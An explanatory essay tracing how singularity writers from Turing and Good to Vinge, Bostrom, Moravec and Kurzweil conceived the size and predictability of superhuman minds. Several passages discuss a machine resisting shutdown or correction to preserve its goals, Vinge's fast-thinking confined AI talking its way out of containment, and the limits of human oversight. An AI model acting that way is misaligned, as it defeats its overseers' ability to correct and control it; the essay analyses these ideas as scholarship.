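# How singularity writers have conceived the size and predictability of superhuman intelligence

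## The size and the predictability of a superhuman mind as two questions

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history when minds smarter than humans come into existence and older ways of forecasting the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word this sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he thought the new minds might be computers, computer networks, people closely linked with machines, or people with biologically improved brains. He expected any of these routes to lead to a point "where our models must be discarded".

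That account contains a claim about size, that the new minds are well above ours, and a claim about predictability, that we cannot foresee what such minds will do or cannot follow what they think. Unpredictability mostly does not follow from size, though people who write about the singularity often assert the two together as if it did. Explaining why it doesn't follow requires some vocabulary.

The standard early definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. A program that only plays chess therefore does not qualify, however well it plays. The definition sets a minimum level of ability but no maximum, and it leaves open what the intellect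 runs on and whether it is conscious.

One way such a mind might arise is through an intelligence explosion, an idea that comes from the statistician I. J. Good. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the argument, lays out the steps. Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than any human. Because designing machines is intellectual work, this machine is better at it than its makers. It can therefore design a machine better than the best they could design, which was the machine itself. The new machine can do the same, and each machine in the sequence will be more intelligent than the last as long as each uses its ability to design a better one. Chalmers calls a machine that has just passed the most intelligent human AI+. He reserves AI++, or superintelligence, for a machine at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument assumes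 that intelligence can be compared across very different systems. Chalmers grants this assumption to get started and admits that a critic might not accept it.

Chalmers uses "singularity" to mean simply the intelligence explosion. The discussion forum LessWrong, following the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, sorts uses of the word into three schools: Ray Kurzweil's accelerating change, or exponential growth in information technology; Good's intelligence explosion; and Vinge's event horizon. Only the event-horizon school includes human incomprehension in the idea. Someone who follows Good can believe, without contradiction, that the machines will be immensely more capable than we are and that we already know a fair amount about what they will do.

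### Faster, more numerous, or better

A superhuman mind could be ahead of ours in more than one way, so there is no single answer to how far ahead it would be. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a group that read the book together in 2014, compares these to the ways one baker can be better than another, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

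A speed superintelligence does everything a human intellect does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain close enough to reproduce its behaviour, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's passage, in which an emulation at ten thousand times human speed would write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times would do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. At those speeds, a four-hour afternoon is equivalent to about four and a half years of human time, and an eight-hour working day to a little over nine hundred years.

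Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities, so a mind that only runs faster is not more intelligent. He distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and either could happen without the other. In a speed explosion, computers double in speed with every two years of design work, and the designers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Physics does limit speed, but Chalmers doubts that human brains are anywhere near that limit.

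A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. Bostrom imagines a planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one in every ten billion people born is a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre, seven hundred thousand of them would be alive there at once. This concept is broader than his 1997 notion of superintelligence, which excluded companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are not intellects and that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

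It is doubtful that extra scientists would produce results at anything like that rate. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* counted significant advances in science and technology from four lists and reported that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, leaving total output flat. The commenter blamed the organisation of science, arguing that a scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members find. Others answered that earlier generations had made the easy discoveries, and a physicist who worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment in that field had been harder than the last. The commenter's explanation implies that the giant planet would gain little until somebody reorganised its science, whereas the physicist's implies that it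 would gain, but with more work for each discovery. Another participant pointed out that the evidence people usually cite fits both explanations.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in quality. Bostrom's example is the difference between people and chimpanzees. Intensive training by human instructors does not give a chimpanzee complex language or long-range planning. Bostrom doubts that raw processing power explains the difference, since elephants and whales probably have more of it than we do. He attributes the difference to particular features of human brain architecture. A quality superintelligence would exceed us by at least as much as we exceed those animals, perhaps through mental faculties that no human has had.

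The three forms suit different work. *Superintelligence 5* observes that a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom adds that any of the forms could in time build the others, so the differences matter most early on. The differences also affect how to interpret numerical claims. "A million times faster" and "a million times as many" both have clear meanings, though the second is a poor guide to output. Nobody has a unit for quality, and "a million times smarter" has no agreed meaning.

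### Four things one might predict

Predictability comes apart in a similar way. A person who asks whether we could predict a superhuman mind may be asking about any of these:

- its single actions: the next move, the next sentence, the particular design it settles on;
- the results it brings about: who wins the game, whether the bridge stands;
- its goals: what it is trying to achieve;
- the content of its thoughts: the ideas and reasons that lead it to act as it does.

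A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict before the game starts who will win, but not what the grandmaster will play on move twelve. The prediction depends on knowing the grandmaster's goal, which is to win. The beginner has no access to the grandmaster's thoughts during play, but might follow some of them afterwards with a patient explanation.

Yudkowsky worked through a sharper version in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Suppose Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, plays an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he can only look for the best move he can see, so his guess in any given position is the same for both. Believing that Kasparov is the better player therefore means putting more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won.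 That belief is testable, although it doesn't predict any move. Similarly, a passenger being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving. According to the essay, this confidence depends on the friend wanting the passenger to catch the flight, planning competently, and knowing the city.

Single actions are the hardest of the four to foresee, and the reason has little to do with the size of the gap. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry named after this mixture of ignorance about actions and confidence about outcomes, uses the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by making those moves. Its programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built something that played better than they did. The exceptions are domains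 so simple that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses. Yampolskiy (2019), a computer scientist's paper on the limits of AI safety, presents a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. The proof covers only specific actions, so it doesn't rule out a beginner correctly predicting that the grandmaster will win.

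Thoughts differ from actions in that people can follow a thought later even if they failed to foresee it. Few mathematics students could have anticipated the proof of a famous theorem, but many can check it line by line once it is written down. Calling a superintelligence unpredictable is therefore a weaker claim than calling it incomprehensible, and evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for the other.

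### Why size does not settle predictability

The event-horizon school has an argument that would link the two questions. In LessWrong's summary, predicting an agent requires being at least as smart as the agent, so once there are agents smarter than us, what follows is beyond anything we can imagine. Predicting exact actions does require this in any domain of real complexity, but predicting results does not, as the beginner's correct forecast shows. The LessWrong entry on Vingean uncertainty rejects the idea that we are "epistemically helpless" before smarter minds.

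In chess, the result becomes easier to predict as the gap in skill widens. A beginner may draw against a slightly stronger opponent but will almost certainly lose to a grandmaster. Yet the beginner can't foresee the moves of any stronger opponent, however small the gap.

A superhuman mind's goals are harder to predict than a chess program's, which the rules more or less supply. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) nonetheless gives three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want, even if it is too complex for humans to analyse fully. If its designers are competent enough to give it a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it may have kept human motives, though Bostrom warns that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Finally, some intermediate steps, such as staying in existence and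 keeping one's goals unchanged, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so we may be able to predict those steps even if we know almost nothing about the final goal. He argues that this last method works better for smarter agents, because they are more likely to recognise which means serve their ends.

It is just as possible for a mind to be only slightly more intelligent than ours and still be unpredictable. In the same paper, Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent a mind is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. His examples include a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The chess beginner can no longer predict the result against a slightly stronger opponent who may have taken a bribe to lose, or who does not care about winning and wants to finish with both knights in the corners. The passenger likewise cannot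 predict whether they will reach the airport in time if the friend at the wheel secretly wants them to miss the flight.

The two questions are partly connected, because the way in which a mind exceeds ours affects what it thinks. An emulation of a human being running a million times faster would presumably think in human concepts, and its notes would be hard to read mainly because there would be nine centuries of them per working day. A mind that was better in quality might use concepts its readers lacked, and slowing it down might not help them. Singularity writers flatly disagree about whether there are concepts that no human could acquire, even with unlimited time and paper.

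### What a forecast of danger assumes

Much of the interest in these questions comes from the fear of catastrophe. Chalmers lists the end of the human race among the possible consequences of an intelligence explosion, along with a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty. These are all predictions about what superhuman minds would bring about, and so is the forecast that nothing terrible will happen. Anyone who holds that we can know nothing about such minds has to give up both the warning and the reassurance. Vinge did not go that far in practice, since he named physical extinction as one possibility in the same essay in which he told readers to discard their models.

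The size and the predictability of a superhuman mind affect a forecast of its impact in different ways. Size affects whether the machine could get its way against human resistance, and how much it could change if it did. Whether the outcome would be good for humans depends on the machine's goals. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but should expect to lose. If the grandmaster is instead the beginner's partner in a team event, the gap in skill is the same and the moves are just as hard to predict, but the beginner should expect to win.

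Bostrom argues that if very different goals all give a machine reason to preserve itself and to protect those goals from change, people who try to switch it off or correct it may come into conflict with it, whatever its ultimate goal. This argument doesn't depend on predicting any single action or knowing the machine's thoughts, but it does assume that the machine steadily pursues a goal and that the usual means, such as self-preservation, are useful in its situation. Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such means. A critic does better to challenge those assumptions than to insist that superintelligence is unknowable.

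Proposed safeguards also depend on different predictions. An overseer who approves each of the machine's steps in advance has to judge where single actions will lead, and a weaker mind is worst at judging the actions of a stronger one. An overseer who reads the machine's reasoning has to understand its thoughts. A designer who fixes the goal and then leaves the machine alone needs neither ability, but must get the goal right. Vinge doubted that locking the machine up would work instead. He argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that led to its release, though he did not say what the advice would be.

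## From Wiener and Good to Vinge's unknowable future, 1951 to 1993

People predicted that machines would overtake human thought before anyone called the event a "singularity". Alan Turing did so in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He said that once machines began to think, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so he expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Turing did not estimate how far machines would surpass people, but he expected intellectuals to have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying, which suggests that he thought this would be difficult but worthwhile.

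The word "singularity" comes from a conversation about technology between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled it in a memorial tribute, Ulam (1958). Technology's ever faster progress seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. The singularity Ulam described does not require a machine smarter than a person, and Vinge, who quoted the remark in 1993, thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

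### Wiener's learning machines and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried that people would lose track of what their machines were doing. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His main evidence was an IBM program that played draughts (checkers).

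The simplest game-playing program of the period scored each possible move by adding up quantities such as pieces gained or lost and freedom of movement, each with a fixed weight, and played the move with the highest total. A learning program also kept a record of past games. From time to time it stopped playing to work out which weights would have best fitted the games won, as opposed to those lost or drawn, then resumed play with them. According to Wiener, after ten to twenty hours of this the draughts program was markedly better than the person who had programmed it. It could still consider only the factors it had been given, and it was clumsy in the endgame because it applied the same strategy to a nearly empty board as to a full one. Even so, both its tactics and the weights it settled on could be quite unforeseen.

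Wiener conceded that, in principle, we may be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build "sooner or later". But understanding might take longer than the machine takes to finish its task, and he would not promise it within any given number of years or generations. Criticism that came after the task was finished would be useless. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to brake, and to a bottle factory set to maximum production whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. If nobody can step in once the machine is running, Wiener argued, we must be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want. For example, a machine that had learned to fight from war games could lose the country while winning on points if the scoring left out what the country cared about.

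Wiener was making a claim about predictability and almost none about size. His machines need only be fast and able to learn. He said that a machine can outdo people at a task without exceeding their intelligence, and he expected that for a long time there would be some level of reasoning at which the brain was better, though that level might keep rising.

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's draughts program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. In its central passage, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in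 magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's argument concerns where a machine's goals come from, and it does not refute Wiener's main point. A programmer can write every rule and still not foresee where the rules lead, as Samuel's own program illustrated. Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner by doing exactly what he had asked, which required no will of its own. Samuel's reply does have force against the older fear, which Wiener took from Butler, that machines will come to dominate people. If a machine has only the aims its programmer gave it, anyone who holds this fear has to explain how it would come to want control.

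Samuel held to his view for at least two decades. In draft comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later preoccupation with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and his fears largely unjustified. He also said that Wiener had underestimated computers in the early 1950s. Computers were now a million times faster than the brain, he wrote, and he confidently expected them to move into many areas that Wiener had thought closed to them. Samuel therefore rejected most of Wiener's fears even though he expected more of machines than Wiener had.

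### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good introduced the question of size in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

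Chalmers's reconstruction of the argument starts with a machine only slightly better than the best human. Good's version starts with one that is already far better, so his definition assumes part of the gap between human and superhuman intelligence. Good also left out a premise that Chalmers includes, that the first machine was designed by the humans it can now outdo. Even with that premise, the argument covers only one round of improvement. For the explosion to continue, each new machine must also be able to improve on its own design, and improvements must not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them. Yudkowsky notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

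Good briefly addressed how a machine would get from the human level to ultraintelligence. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that, if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no calculation for the factor of two. His remark implies that the engineering gap between a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person and one far beyond the cleverest person is small. Later arguments for a rapid take-off also depend on this assumption.

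Good's paper uses a factor of a million twice, for the machine's monetary value and for its speed, but not for its intelligence. An economist had put John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or 10¹⁷ pounds. He thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but added that the value could turn out to be negative, because the machine might instead make the human race redundant. He also expected computers to reach a pulse rate a million times the brain's, but he did not infer that they would be a million times as capable. By his count, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and they work in parallel to an extent that no computer of the time approached. He concluded that the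 machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" too, though he was not certain, because some of the brain's machinery may only compensate for unreliable neurons.

Good predicted how the first ultraintelligent machine would work but declined to do so for its successors. He expected the first to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn through reward and punishment, much as a child does. His own theory of how groups of neurons represent meanings would partly explain its behaviour. It would need a good command of ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He expected the intelligence explosion to change society "in an unimaginable way".

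These are admissions of ignorance about future designs and their social effects. Good did not argue that people would be unable to follow an explanation, and a machine that teaches its instructor, or tells us how to control it, would have to be able to give one. He also left open whether later machines would think faster or better, how many rounds of improvement there would be, and whether anything would stop the process. He did judge it more probable than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

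### The story nobody could write

Vinge reached the subject through fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!", published in the magazine *Analog* in March 1966, is about a chimpanzee with artificially amplified intelligence. The obvious sequel would have been about the first amplified human, but Vinge never wrote it. When he once tried something similar, *Analog*'s editor, John Campbell, rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), where he wrote that he had started from a straightforward extrapolation of technology and found himself going over an abyss.

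In a January 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, Vinge broadened Campbell's objection to one character into a claim about history. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". In a passage quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge wrote that once people create minds more intelligent than themselves, history will reach a transition as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and we will no longer be able to make sense of the world. He added that this already haunted some science-fiction writers, because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible.

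The comparison with a black hole can support a weaker or a stronger claim about predictability. At the centre of a black hole the equations of general relativity give infinite values, which physicists usually take as a sign that they need a better theory. Around the centre is an event horizon, and no information from inside it reaches an outside observer, whatever theory they use. Vinge used both ideas. In the 1987 collection he described a place "where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied", which leaves room for new models that work. He had made the full unknowability claim by 1995, when he told an interviewer for *Wired*, in words preserved by Elon University, that the reason for the name was that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

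### The 1993 essay

Vinge explained his reasons at greatest length in a paper he gave in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) is a lightly revised version for the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge thought Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He argued that people could no more use a machine of the kind Good described as a tool than rabbits, robins or chimpanzees can use people as one.

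Vinge based his argument that progress would speed up on a comparison with evolution. Animals can adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to live or die in the real world, which "acts as its own simulator". People can imagine what would happen if they acted differently, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Machines would run such simulations much faster still. Vinge concluded that we were entering a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals.

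The analogy supports the claim of faster progress better than it supports the comparison with animals. When human ancestors began to test ideas in their heads, they gained a new method as well as speed. The next step, as Vinge describes it here, is the same method on faster equipment. That would bring inventions sooner, perhaps enormously sooner, but it doesn't show that humans could never have reached them. Vinge needed a further claim about better ways of thinking to show that, which he made later in the essay.

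#### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge drew the distinction while arguing against Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology who thought people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. As part of that argument, Vinge asked readers to imagine being the prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers, locked at home with only limited data access to the outside. At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the jailers, so the prisoner could spend a decade perfecting a plan in a little over five minutes of the jailers' time.

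Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a human but much faster. He asked readers to imagine being such a mind, held prisoner by people who think far more slowly. Readers can picture this because the prisoner thinks as they do and only has more time. Vinge was confident that the prisoner would escape, but this assumes that the prisoner wants to leave.

Vinge thought that a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. For a confined mind running a million times faster than its human jailers, three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years. Elsewhere in the essay, he says that any mind whose capacity stays the same comes to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which the confined mind would reach in a day or two of outside time. On this view, speed alone would give a mind a great advantage only briefly,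 before it ran out of new thoughts.

Vinge wrote that strong superhumanity would take more than "cranking up the clock speed". He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like, but asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He clearly expected the answer to be no. In the original paper he added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. This qualification, which he dropped from the magazine version, attributes the difference to how the mind is built.

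If a dog's mind could never reach human insight, however long it ran, then extra time cannot make up for every difference between minds. This doesn't show that any possible mind exceeds ours as ours exceeds a dog's. People might lack abilities that no amount of time could supply, or they might lack only time and memory. Vinge assumed, without separate argument, that minds that far beyond ours are possible. He thought most speculation about superintelligence relied on the weak model, and that the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about the strong one.

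The essay gives only one figure for overall ability, in a passage about building rules of conduct into a machine. Vinge imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities "in every way", which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. This treats capability as the amount of work the slave can do, and gives no idea of what it could think that its owner could not. Vinge thought such a slave a wonderful dream but doubted it would ever exist, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals.

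#### Minds that merge

When Vinge returned to strong superhumanity at the end of the essay, he wrote much more about communication than about cleverness. People exchange thoughts through speech and writing, which carry very little compared with what goes on inside a brain. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths, including rates far above those of speech or writing. At high enough rates, they could copy pieces of themselves into one another or merge them, and a self could grow or shrink to suit the problem it was working on.

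Vinge reached a similar conclusion by considering immortality. He argued that a mind must keep growing if it is to live indefinitely without repeating itself like a tape loop. He asked what fellow-feeling such a mind, once it had become great enough, could have with the person it once was. The later being would contain everything the earlier one was, but so much more that the old notion of personal survival would hardly fit.

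Vinge concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which he thought assumed isolated, unchanging minds joined by low-bandwidth links. He thought some ethics might still apply, perhaps including rules for telling oneself from others by the bandwidth of the connection. He saw an early hint of such an ethics in a rule he remembered as Good's, though he could not find the source: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors."

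Vinge had hoped that the singularity might come about more safely through people than through machines. Much of his essay promotes what he called intelligence amplification, using networks and better interfaces to make people more capable. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. But he ended up unsure that this route was safer, because amplified individuals might form a sinister elite, and a mind built from scratch might be more benign than one that inherited the human tendency toward deadly competition.

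### What each ground for unknowability would prove

In his writings up to 1993, Vinge gave three reasons for thinking that the future after the Singularity is unknowable: an author cannot write a character smarter than himself, animals cannot understand people, and the minds of that time would no longer be separate selves. He did not say how these reasons are related. They are independent and lead to different conclusions.

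To write a brilliant character's plan in convincing detail, an author has to think of the plan. If this argument is sound, nobody can specify in advance the particular thoughts and actions of a smarter mind. But the author may still be right about who wins, like the beginner at chess, and people may still be able to follow the plan once somebody explains it. The argument applies much less to weak superhumanity, because an author can spend a month on a reply that the character gives in a second.

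Comparing us to animals leads to a stronger conclusion. If superhuman minds were to us as we are to Bostrom's chimpanzees, we could never understand their thoughts, even if they were explained to us, and we might not understand some of their goals either. Greater speed or a small lead in intelligence would not justify this conclusion, which depends on a gap like the one between us and chimpanzees. The fast dog example assumes the same kind of gap. Even that gap would not make every prediction impossible, since animals anticipate some of what people do, as Vinge's critics pointed out in 1998 before he softened his claim.

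If Vinge is right about the merging of selves, many questions about the future have no clear answer because they assume distinct persons, such as how many people there will be, who will own what, and whether a particular individual survived. This difficulty has little to do with superior intelligence. It would also arise if ordinary human minds could copy and merge parts of themselves without becoming any smarter, and a single superintelligence that never merged with anything would not raise it. Merging would therefore undermine our ethics and our ways of describing a society, but a forecast such as "the machines will control the energy supply" would still make sense. Vinge could also describe the merging in a few sentences, which makes it an awkward example of something we cannot know.

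None of the three establishes that the future is "completely unknowable". Together they would rule out predicting it in detail, ever understanding some thoughts, and confidently using ideas such as personal identity. They would still allow forecasts of broad results in many cases, and Vinge made several himself.

### The date, the speed and the symptoms

Vinge expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

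Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, and that computers might therefore fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Vinge acknowledged that if this second group was right, the Singularity might never happen.

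Vinge thought the software for self-aware machines would probably take many false starts, so the machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This delay makes a sudden change more likely, because the first working program would have more than a brain's worth of computing power from the start.

Vinge thought the change would probably be faster than any technical revolution so far, and perhaps happen "in the blink of an eye". He mentioned a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take a matter of hours, and asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, later. Developments that people had thought were a million years off would probably arrive in the next century. The triggering event might surprise even the researchers responsible, whom he imagined protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had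 only been "tweaking some parameters".

Before that, he told readers, there should be symptoms:

- Automation would replace people in higher and higher-level jobs. Truly productive work would fall to a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity, and the old predictions of technological unemployment would finally come true.
- Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. When Vinge began writing, it had seemed easy to think of ideas that would take decades to become familiar. By 1993 the lead seemed more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older.
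- The science-fiction writers' difficulty would reach other creative fields. He had heard comic-book writers worry about how to produce spectacular effects once ordinary technology could make anything visible.

Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to keep improving it. Some computers would be very powerful, and signal processing would be good enough to make digital devices seem analogue, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

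## Size estimated from computing power, 1988 to 2005

Vinge cited Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power when he dated the Singularity, but he made little use of it to say how far a superhuman mind would surpass ours. Moravec, and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil, tried to quantify this gap by estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does, then comparing that figure with the computing power they expected future computers to have.

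### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it unusually well and robot vision programs do some of the same work. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small patches of the image, roughly ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec concluded that matching its overall behaviour would take about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

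Moravec's estimate in his book *Mind Children* (1988) was 10¹³, a tenth of his 1998 figure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), a short history of his own forecasts, he recalled that he had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The choice matters because, on the figures in his 1998 paper, the brain has a thousand times as many neurons as the retina but a hundred thousand times its volume. Either way, he had to assume that the rest of the brain does about as much computing, per neuron or per cubic centimetre, as the retina does.

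Moravec thought chess supported his estimate. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and a brain ten times as powerful, working at one three-hundredth efficiency, would fit the result just as well.

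These figures measure how hard it is for a computer to imitate the brain, and the size of the gap changes when a person imitates a computer instead. Moravec estimated that a person carrying out a computer's instructions manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. By that measure, a 1,000-MIPS machine was already more than a billion times faster than a person.

### Kurzweil's factor of a billion

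In 2005, Kurzweil repeated the retina calculation in *The Singularity Is Near* and added two more. Lloyd Watts, who built software models of hearing, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations per second (cps). The regions responsible contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, which suggests about 10¹⁴ cps for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸ cps, which suggests a total of 10¹⁵ cps.

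The three estimates fall within a factor of ten of each other. Kurzweil took this agreement as support for the method, then adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious. However, all three start from circuits for sensing or movement that engineers had already learned to imitate, not from the parts of the brain that people use to write a proof.

The 10¹⁶ figure is for a program that reproduces what each brain region does. Copying a particular person's mind might require simulating the individual connections. For such a simulation, the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² transactions per second and 10³ calculations per transaction to get 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

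Kurzweil dated the Singularity by multiplying the computing power a thousand dollars would buy by the number of thousand-dollar purchases the world would make each year. He expected yearly spending on computation to reach a trillion dollars by 2030, enough for a billion such purchases. He calculated humanity's total computing power by assuming ten billion people at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each.

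| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| What $1,000 buys (cps) | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| New computing power per year (cps) | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| All human brains (cps) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly output divided by all human brains | 1 | 10⁹ |

Kurzweil projected that in the early 2030s the world would add as much computing power each year as all human brains have. He allowed for up to a thousand times more if people used specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet. But he did not count this as the Singularity, because he thought it would not yet expand our intelligence profoundly. He dated the Singularity to 2045 because by then the computing power added in a single year would be a billion times that of all human brains.

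The billion comes entirely from the first row of the table, where computing becomes a billion times cheaper in about fifteen years. At that rate, the computing a dollar buys doubles roughly every six months. Yet in a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil gave the doubling time for information technology as about a year, which would make a billionfold increase take thirty years. With steady yearly doubling from 2030, output in 2045 would be only about 33,000 times the human total, so his figure requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

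Kurzweil pointed out that his date hardly depends on the estimate for the brain. He calculated that if the true figure were a thousand times higher, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. His estimate of size is much more sensitive to that figure. If a brain needs 10¹⁹ cps, all human brains together come to 10²⁹, and the factor for 2045 drops from a billion to a million.

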